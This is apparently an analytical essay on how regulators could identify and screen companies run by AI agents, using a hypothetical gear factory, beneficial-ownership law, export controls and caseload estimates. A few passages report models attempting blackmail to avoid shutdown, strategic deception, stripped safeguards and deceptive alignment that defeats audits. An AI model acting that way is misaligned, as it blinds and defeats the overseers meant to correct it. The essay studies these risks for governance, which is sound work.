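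The remaining candidate for controller is the agent. In the version of Hawthorn where the agent is too expensive to stop, it makes most of the decisions. But to name it as the controller, an official would have to specify what the agent consists of. It might use a dozen copies of one model, some cheaper models for routine work, a file of memories and a set of instructions. The developer replaces the main model every few months, and the operator might switch to a rival's model and keep the memories and passwords. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, the legal scholars and philosopher who proposed the "A-corp", compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replaced every plank. If an official named the current model as Hawthorn's controller in March, the model could be gone by June while the business ran as before.

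### Why the law can't name the agent

The American definition of control doesn't specify who or what can hold it. An official could find that an AI agent controls Hawthorn through "other means" without contradicting the text in the eCFR. But the finding would have no legal effect, because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't own shares, receive an order or pay a penalty.

Company law adds another obstacle. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporate code requires directors to be natural persons, so Hawthorn can't appoint the agent to its board even if Brandt wants to. If Keane resigned, Brandt would have to find another human willing to sign. The rule is meant to ensure that someone answers for the company, but it also means that every AI-run Delaware corporation has a human name where an inspector looks first.

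American law lets one legal entity manage another if the managed firm isn't a corporation (Rhee, 2025, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*). Rhee argues that once AI systems have self-awareness and agency, the law could make them legal persons and let them manage private, non-corporate firms. Under this proposal, corporations would keep human directors because corporations matter more to the rest of society. Letting AI systems manage firms legally would help an inspector when owners appointed an AI manager openly, but owners who wanted to conceal one could keep a human in the post.

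### A company with no human members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that an AI system may be able to run a company with no human owner under existing US law. A limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of shareholders, and a private operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. Someone could form an LLC as its only member, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a particular computer system's decisions, and then withdraw. The LLC would go on owning property and signing contracts, so the AI system could act through it without being a legal person itself.

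Many American statutes dissolve an LLC that goes without members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern's approach therefore needs either a favourable state law or a second LLC, so that the two can own each other and each has a member. Elm and Fir, the two companies in the ring of circular ownership, had an outside founder with a minority stake, but these two LLCs would have no outside owner.

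LoPucki argued that the law should forbid such companies because they would let people avoid responsibility and would be useful mainly to criminals. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, thinks that later rules, including American and European requirements to report beneficial owners, partly met this concern, but knows of no jurisdiction with a law aimed specifically at companies formed by algorithms. The American requirement has been much weaker since FinCEN exempted domestic companies.

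Others find the idea of a firm managed by AI less radical. *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* (Watson, 2021) argues that the business corporation has been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century. The English East India Company's 1657 charter required a permanent stock of capital, and its directors came to serve that capital rather than the particular people who had supplied it. Watson wonders whether replacing human intelligence on boards that already work under such constraints would make much difference. It would to an inspector, because the East India Company's directors could refuse an order, give evidence or go to prison, and a government could question them to find out what they intended.

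Armour and Eidenmüller, whose work Watson discusses, expect an intermediate step in which a parent company with human managers owns "self-driving subsidiaries". They would make the company liable when its algorithms fail and require it to carry insurance. This structure would be easier to police than Bayern's LLC because people manage the parent.

### Naming whoever benefits

Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, sorts the possibilities into four cases in Knobel, in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*:

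- A person controls the company and uses AI to invent a false identity for the register.
- A person controls the companies and uses AI to automate their registration.
- A person registers the company but lets only AI control it.
- AI both registers and controls the company.

Knobel treats the false identity as a kind of nominee and the automated registration as a version of the old trade in ready-made shelf companies. Circular ownership isn't new either. Someone who arranges for two companies to own each other still manages their bank accounts and signs their contracts, so officials can identify that person as the one in control. At the expensive version of Hawthorn, an official looking for whoever does these things would find the agent.

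Hawthorn is a company that a person registered and AI controls. Knobel excludes simple automation from this category. Someone who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another has made the decisions in advance and still controls the company. But a founder with no technical background who only pays for an AI service, and can't influence what it does, isn't a beneficial owner through control. The law might still treat that founder as a beneficial owner because they own the shares.

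Knobel proposes adding benefit to the test, so that anyone who gains from an AI-controlled company, especially financially, would count as a beneficial owner. Colombia's test already includes the right to receive dividends. Registers would have to collect details of bank accounts, assets and payments as well as passports. At least one person could be held liable for harm the company caused.

This test works for Brandt, who receives Hawthorn's dividends, though her shares would have identified her anyway. It is more useful when an LLC has no members and its profits go to someone's personal account. But, as Knobel recognises, it depends on humans continuing to use AI for their own gain. If Hawthorn's agent put every dollar of profit into new production lines, there would be no dividends to trace. Almost anyone could also count as benefiting, including employees, the lender and the operator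 who collects a fee. And the test identifies who receives the money, not who decides to build the next plant.

The new EU regulation already counts people who benefit from a company, so its fallback to a legal entity would matter only for a company with no human owner, controller or beneficiary. Suppose Brandt transfers her shares to an LLC named Ivy, whose operating agreement binds it to follow the agent, and then withdraws from Ivy. Hawthorn then bids for a German bearing maker. German officials would first look for a human, and would probably decide on Keane because he signs everything. If they concluded that Keane controlled nothing and that nobody else fitted the definition, they would fall back to Ivy, at the top of the chain.

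The search would stop there, before reaching the agent. An AI system isn't a legal person or a trust. It also isn't an "entity", a word the regulation uses for organisations formed under a country's law. Officials using the fallback can therefore never name the agent, however strong the evidence that it runs Ivy and Hawthorn. Even a law that made AI systems legal persons would change the answer only when officials could find no human owner or beneficiary.

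### Thin and thick identity

Attributing control of a firm to an AI system would combine two tasks that Arbel and colleagues separate. "Thin" identity means linking each thing an AI system does to a human who answers for it, much as banks must know their customers. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart as agents with stable, coherent goals.

In one example, a person lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the AI systems involved used a defence contractor's network without permission. The records list a version of the assistant that nobody claims, and some of the other models no longer exist. With thin identity, investigators could find the human whose system it was. They would need thick identity to know which AI system to restrict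 and whether it still existed under another name.

The human owners of an A-corp, a proposed type of company managed by an AI system, would appear on a public record, and a change of owner would take effect only once recorded. The AI manager would hold a master digital key and could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as the right to buy goods worth up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the permission before acting, and the digital certificate on each act would show which permission the AI system had used. The company couldn't escape liability by claiming that a subordinate AI system had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat every certified act as the company's own.

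Incentives would produce thick identity, meaning that the A-corps that survive would behave as single agents with consistent goals. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so an A-corp's manager would share its key only with systems whose goals match its own. A-corps that shared their keys carelessly would waste their assets and fail. Fines would deter the survivors because they need the money, and nobody would have to settle how many AI systems each one contained.

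At Hawthorn, this design would replace the mailbox with a clear record of which key signed each contract, which would answer the question about credentials. It wouldn't show whether Brandt could take back the master key at an acceptable cost. The incentive argument should also trouble anyone worried about a build-up of factories, because the incentives select for companies that are good at keeping and accumulating resources. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and consider legal mandates, enforced at points such as access to computing power.

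Other scholars think the law should deal only with people. Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the question is how to divide rights and duties among people when machines do good or harm. The legal scholar Noam Kolt wants rules that keep a responsible human identifiable behind every AI agent. Arbel and colleagues reply that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Walmart, the employee would have no reason to stop. Owners who took reasonable care may also be unable to predict or prevent what their AI agents do.

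The people-only view works well for an injured customer of Hawthorn. Brandt and her company pay, and the risk of paying gives her a reason to read the agent's contracts and keep the agent easy to replace. The view works less well for an official trying to learn who is behind a new plant, because Brandt can be liable for the plant without having decided to build it. Brensing proposes putting companies like Hawthorn inside a holding company controlled by people, who could then reverse the arrangement, and is developing a pilot with EU limited companies. Whether those people had more power than Brandt would again depend on how much they would lose by switching the agent off.

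## What a screening system for AI control would need

If Congress created an authority to do for companies like Hawthorn what CFIUS does for foreign purchases, its steps would be similar. It would learn of the case, find out who controls the company, judge the danger and set conditions. But Ruth Brandt never sells a share, no foreign buyer appears, and officials couldn't send a questionnaire to the controller they suspect. Each step would need changes, starting with the event that opens a case.

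### What would start a case

The obvious trigger for filing is delegation: a company would have to file once it let an AI system decide, say, five of the ten important matters on the CFIUS list. Hawthorn's agent decides eight. It is hard to establish the date when a company crossed that threshold. Keane's board resolution shows when he handed over hiring and the smaller contracts, but he still signs the larger ones, and there is no record of when he stopped reading them.

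A yearly statement would avoid this problem. Each director would certify which matters an AI system decides and how many of its proposals people refused, and a false statement would be an offence. Companies already file annual returns, so this would add little paperwork. The count of refusals is the weak point, because Keane could refuse one trivial proposal a month and appear to be overseeing the system.

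Filing could instead be required when a company loses the power to take authority back from its agent. In the cheap version of Hawthorn, replacing the agent costs $40,000, less than half a per cent of the company's $9 million value. In the expensive version it costs $4 million, or 44 per cent. A filing threshold of 25 per cent would easily separate the two. But plenty of ordinary software would cross that line too. A factory that permanently lost its stock and accounting system might also be idle for months, though that system does not run the company. So the trigger would have to require both dependence on the system and delegation of authority to it. It would also come late, since a company that reaches 25 per cent is already expensive to put right.

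Growth is much easier to observe than who runs a company. A company in a sensitive sector, such as robot-making, might have to file when it adds more than $50 million of plant in a year, whoever runs it. The electricity company, the building inspector and the machine suppliers would all have records of the expansion, and officials would ask who made the decisions only after the expansion had triggered a review. Many human-run companies would have to file, and Hawthorn wouldn't have to until it grew. That seems acceptable, because a gear factory with 80 employees isn't dangerous merely because an AI system runs it.

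The best arrangement is probably the one that screening authorities already use, in which numerical thresholds determine when a company must report and a more open test determines when the authority may review it. Growth would trigger the duty to report, and delegation combined with dependence would let the authority review a company of any size.

### A rule about who uses the chips

In export controls, the United States has recently shifted its attention from who owns a technology to who uses it. Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre and rents its processors over the internet to a laboratory in Beijing. The chips never go to China, and no Chinese company owns any of them. American officials had held since 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to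 Supercomputing Capabilities*.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to close a way round the limits on shipping chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council were behind the text. The headquarters test is older than the rule, and guidance from BIS (2026) had already applied it to chip sales in May.

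The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

Several details in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) would help anyone drafting a screening trigger for AI-run firms. Officials add up the computing power of linked data centres that pool their resources and work as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large site into ten small ones. A later change of use also counts, even if the person who now holds the chips had no part in the original sale. A company that began under human management and drifted into AI management presents the same difficulty. Data centres that were already serving customers covered by the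 rule have 90 days to get a licence. A law on AI-run firms could treat companies that are already AI-run when it takes effect in a similar way.

The rule wouldn't find Hawthorn, though. An agent that manages a factory of 80 people might need only a few chips' worth of computing, less than a hundredth of the threshold. If the agent did rent a thousand processors, the data centre would list its customer as Hawthorn of Indiana, which is true but wouldn't show who decided to rent them. The rule also works because few companies make these chips and buyers can't easily do without them. Delegation has no such bottleneck, since any director can do it by email.

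### What the company would have to disclose

The chip rules are a better model for the filing. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, an exporter who applied for a licence had to list the customer's remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, including users whose ultimate parent was there. An independent laboratory also had to confirm the capabilities of every shipment before it left the United States, so officials didn't have to rely on the applicant for the technical facts.

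A filing by an AI-run firm could follow the same pattern, with an outside check for each entry.

| The company states | An inspector checks | How the answer could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its version and its developer | The developer's billing records | The company changes models a month later |
| The operator, and who can edit the standing instructions | The edit history | Edits come from an account in a director's name |
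| Who holds the credentials for money and systems | A live attempt to lock the agent out | The director passes the test but never uses the power |
| Which important matters the system decides | Contracts and board minutes | Signatures show who signed, and the agent may have decided |
| The last ten proposals that people refused | Work orders and delivery notes | The company staged the refusals |
| The cost and time of replacing the system | A week with the system switched off | The company prepared for a drill it knew was coming |
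| Other companies that the system runs | The operator's customer list | Copies run under several operators |

The national register that Arbel and colleagues propose would supply some of these answers automatically. It would store each A-corp's public keys, which are published codes that let anyone confirm that a signature came from the holder of the matching secret key. It could also list which assets each key has authority over, up to what amount, in which market and until what date. If the register gave Hawthorn's agent a limit of $250,000, a steel supplier who received a $300,000 order signed with the agent's key would see the check fail within a second, and Hawthorn would need Keane's key to place the order.

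An honest company's delegation would then be on the public record, with its date. Wyoming and Tennessee already do part of this by recognising companies governed by a consensus algorithm. The register wouldn't help much if Keane left his own key with the agent, as he did with the bank's confirmation codes.

Decision records could show whether Keane had read the contracts he signed. Electronic signature services log when a person opens a document and when they sign it. If Keane's log showed a 40-page contract open for nine seconds, that would be better evidence than his refusal rate. The records would have to come from the bank and the signature service, not from the agent. A longer time would not prove that he had read the contract, because he could leave it open without reading it.

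### What could stand in for nationality

An AI system has no home country and may have no track record. An operator in Shanghai or Moscow would still be a warning sign, but officials would also need evidence about the system itself, and every kind they could get has a serious flaw.

Model evaluations are tests that developers or outside laboratories run to find out how a model behaves. They are efficient because one set of tests applies to every company that uses the model. But Hawthorn's agent is the model together with its memories, instructions and tools, and no laboratory tested that combination. A deeper difficulty is that two systems might behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one, as Arbel and colleagues point out. A bad result is therefore much more informative than a good one. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models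 attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. An official who read such a result about Hawthorn's model would have good reason to ask for a switch-off drill, but a clean result would be weak grounds for skipping the drill.

Developers know their own models best, and some of their risk reports include awkward findings. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed in its report on its o1 model that more capable models can deceive strategically. But developers lose business if they alarm their customers, and they write their reports without knowing what an operator will add to the model. Nobody writes a report on a model that strangers have altered. The same article cites a copy of an OpenAI open-weight model (one that anyone can download and change) from which users had removed most of the safeguards.

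That leaves the agent's conduct. Suppose an auditor finds no fraud in any of the 412 proposals that Hawthorn's agent sent to Keane. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the rate of fraud is below about 0.7 per cent, provided that later decisions come from the same pattern. That condition would fail in a case AI safety researchers worry about, called deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to. Such a system would also have a clean record until then.

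Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would reduce the danger. An AI system that can build up assets legally has less to gain from going rogue, the law can confiscate those assets, and other A-corps that depend on trade would have reason to resist one that went rogue. This argument about incentives is sensible, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide this month whether to worry about a particular factory.

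I expect an authority in this position to stop trying to assess intent and rely on the other two parts of the CFIUS analysis, vulnerability and consequence.

An authority would ask what the company could do if its controller turned out badly. The U.S. Steel case is a precedent, because officials worried that an owner might close furnaces without meaning any harm. A candle shop under an AI agent with unknown goals could waste some money, while a maker of robot arms could supply a build-up. The drawback is that every AI-run robot factory falls under the same suspicion, including the well-behaved ones.

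### Conditions that would still bind

Most of the conditions that CFIUS sets keep an owner from controlling a firm. In an AI-run firm, the owner has already lost control, or nearly lost it, so the authority would be trying to restore the owner's control.

Requiring a human director with a veto would not be enough in the expensive version of Hawthorn. Keane already has a veto there, but he can't replace a decision he stops because only the agent knows the machine settings. To make the veto effective, the authority would have to require the company to have people who could carry out a different plan. Two engineers at $150,000 a year each would cost Hawthorn about 3 per cent of its value annually, a heavy expense for a small company, though the same salaries would be a very small one for a large company.

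Spending limits work better, since a bank can enforce them from outside, however much the company depends on the agent. If a limit held a company's plant to 10 per cent growth a year, the plant would take just over seven years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think that robot factories might at first double in one year. An agent could get round the limit by leasing machines or buying on credit, so the limit would have to cover those too.

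Replacing the AI agent is the most complete remedy, but it is hardest at a company that depends on the agent. Five months without production could ruin Hawthorn. The authority could order a gradual handover in which the agent records the machine settings before it is removed, but this would work only if the records were accurate, and staff could check them only by running the machines. Voting control alone may not keep a company running, since Nexperia's administrator had the votes but couldn't run the Chinese plants.

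A forced sale, the strongest remedy CFIUS has, would give the factory a new owner but leave the AI agent in charge of it.

The most useful condition is preventive. While replacing the agent still costs $40,000, the authority could require Hawthorn to keep its settings and supplier terms in files that staff understand, and to run for one week a year without the agent. This is cheap if the company does it from the start. But the authority has to reach companies before they look dangerous, when there are far more of them.

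### How many cases there would be

Of the 347 cases that CFIUS handled in 2025, 114 went as far as an investigation.

Americans filed 501,609 applications for new businesses in October 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, suggests that AI may be part of the reason. At October's rate, Americans would file about 6 million applications a year, but most never lead to a company with staff. The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of October's applications to lead to a business with a payroll within four quarters, or about 334,000 a year at the same rate.

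The table shows how many AI-run firms would have to file each year under three thresholds. The last row assumes that one in 50 new employers is in a sensitive sector, which is a guess.

| Who has to file if AI-run | New businesses a year | If 0.1% are AI-run | If 1% are | If 10% are | Share that would match CFIUS's 347 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new business | 6 million | 6,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 | 0.006% |
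| New businesses with a payroll | 334,000 | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 | 0.1% |
| New businesses with a payroll in a sensitive sector | 6,700 | 7 | 67 | 670 | 5% |

If every new business counted, the authority would have as much work as CFIUS has now once one in 17,000 was run by AI. With the payroll threshold, it would take about one in 960. Only this narrowest rule would leave the authority any spare capacity, but a company with no employees has no payroll, and Duprey observes that almost none of the people behind the current boom plan to hire anyone. A threshold based on staff would therefore leave out the companies where AI has replaced the most people, so the size of the plant would be a better measure.

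These figures also leave out existing companies. The United States has roughly 6 million firms with employees. If one in a hundred of them gradually came under AI management, as Hawthorn did, that would add 60,000 cases, which would take more than 170 years to review at the committee's 2025 rate.

Reviewing operators instead of firms would greatly reduce the load. The Treasury's Known Investor programme, begun as a pilot in 2025, collects detailed information from foreign investors before they submit a deal. An authority could treat the operator in Denver the same way, examining once how its agents take instructions and how a customer can remove them. This would be manageable if 50 operators served most AI-run firms, but a mistake about one operator would then affect thousands of companies. The Treasury also set up an Office of Research and Analysis in 2025, whose scientists, engineers and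 data specialists are the kind of staff these examinations would need.

### Objections

Mistaken findings would be common. Suppose that one in 100 of the companies inspected is AI-run, and that an inspection catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 companies, the inspectors would flag 90 AI-run firms and 495 ordinary ones, so about 85 per cent of their findings would be wrong. A second check with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would leave 81 AI-run firms and about 25 others, so roughly three in four findings would be right. In practice the errors would be related, because a company with a lazy human director would look AI-run on both checks. The growth trigger would help if AI-run firms were more common among fast-growing companies. It would also help to publish a confidence level with each finding and to let companies see the evidence,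 as the court required in the Ralls case.

A government might also want a false finding of AI control. If a state were building a weapons plant under commercial cover, it could put an AI agent in charge of the paperwork and blame the agent when a neighbour complained. Officials would have to look into who paid for the plant even when the evidence for AI control was good.

The economic cost is easier to estimate, because economists have studied how screening affected takeovers. Eichenauer and Wang combined data on cross-border mergers and acquisitions from 2007 to 2022 with the screening rules of 43 countries in the OECD or the EU. They compared newly screened sectors with unscreened ones, before and after the change, which was possible because countries began to screen different sectors in different years. Screening reduced the number of cross-border deals in a sector by 12 to 16 per cent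 on average. An earlier version of the study found the effect particularly among purchases of minority stakes.

A fall in deals isn't necessarily a success, because the evidence doesn't show that the missing buyers were the dangerous ones. Maastricht University's *Screening or deterring investments into the European Union?* reports that neither its own research nor Eichenauer and Wang's could confirm that Chinese or state-controlled investors were behind the decline. Secrecy may be part of the explanation. Cox Today describes work by Miller, a finance researcher, who found that cross-border acquisitions declined once CFIUS could block or discourage them, and who notes that outsiders don't know which deals it investigates or why. Buyers with nothing to hide may stay away because they can't predict the outcome.

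Screening for AI control would impose a different burden. Companies might avoid useful automation, or pay a human to keep signing contracts, to stay below a threshold. A fall of 12 to 16 per cent in the number of deals can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, but it does suggest that the burden would fall widely and that clear published thresholds would reduce it.

Companies could also move abroad, as they do in the scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and the chip controls show how long it can take to close such a loophole. The current US controls began in October 2022 but did not cover remote access until November 2026. In the meantime, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), the Singapore company Megaspeed sold Chinese customers computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, and it is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips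 to China. The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think chips are more likely to be diverted from those countries.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registers if they meet minimum standards, as they already do with ordinary companies. That would take years. Until then, an authority could exert some influence over foreign plants by putting conditions on the sale of goods they need, such as advanced chips or precision machine tools, though this would work only for products that few countries make.

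A single AI system might run 100 small companies, each below every threshold. Officials could borrow from the rule on linked data centres and add up the plant of all companies whose agents share memories, credentials or money. Sharing a model shouldn't be enough, or thousands of unrelated firms would be counted as one. A more telling sign would be a company acting against its own interest, for example by selling gears to another firm in the group below cost even though its owner gained nothing. CFIUS looks for much the same thing when it asks whether five small investors are acting together.

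Finally, some owners would want to hide the arrangement, since they might enjoy the profits but dislike the scrutiny, and nobody at the company would have a reason to report it. Arbel and colleagues expect the same problem with their register. Some customers prefer anonymity for criminal reasons, and others would rather not know, since a business that doesn't check can't easily be blamed. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require AI agents to present credentials and the businesses that deal with them to check, with joint liability for those that don't. A bank that might have to pay for harm Hawthorn causes would have good reason to ask who reads its confirmation codes. This wouldn't catch everybody, but it would make people who deal with the company every day responsible for checking.

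### Other ways to do it

Screening would compete with simpler instruments, and some of them would do parts of the job better.

Governments already license banks, power stations and drug factories, and inspectors visit them. A licence could require a named human who can take over from an AI system, with a yearly test. Nobody would have to prove who controls the company, because the condition would apply to every licence holder. Arbel and colleagues mention a lighter version of their scheme that would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and they suggest that licences could tie the permitted size of an A-corp to its record. Most ordinary manufacturing, such as gear-making, needs no such licence, so this approach would not cover it.

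Liability would give Brandt a reason to keep the agent replaceable, and it needs no case officers. But a company normally shields its owners, so she can lose only the $9 million that Hawthorn is worth. If the agent caused $500 million of damage, she would bear less than 2 per cent of it. Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability as the default, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and would expose owners further if experience showed a need. Knobel would use the benefit test to rethink the limit. Neither approach covers a case Knobel describes, in which a person asks an open-source AI to make money and it sets up companies that the person doesn't own.

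Company registration rules cover every company at little cost. Registrars could check that a human being is applying, perhaps with the puzzles that websites use to block bots, though Knobel expects AI systems to solve these eventually. They could also add a question about AI management to the annual return, but companies would supply the answers themselves. Registers of owners rely on the concept of beneficial ownership, which AI may weaken. According to an article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, the concept is likely to become increasingly obsolete as human involvement in companies shrinks.

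A question about AI control on the annual return would at least produce a list of AI-run firms, which no government has now, and a false answer would give prosecutors something to charge. Licensing could then cover sensitive sectors, and liability could cover most small firms. A CFIUS-style review makes most sense for the remaining companies, such as a manufacturer in an unlicensed trade whose director can't explain why it doubled its plant in a year.
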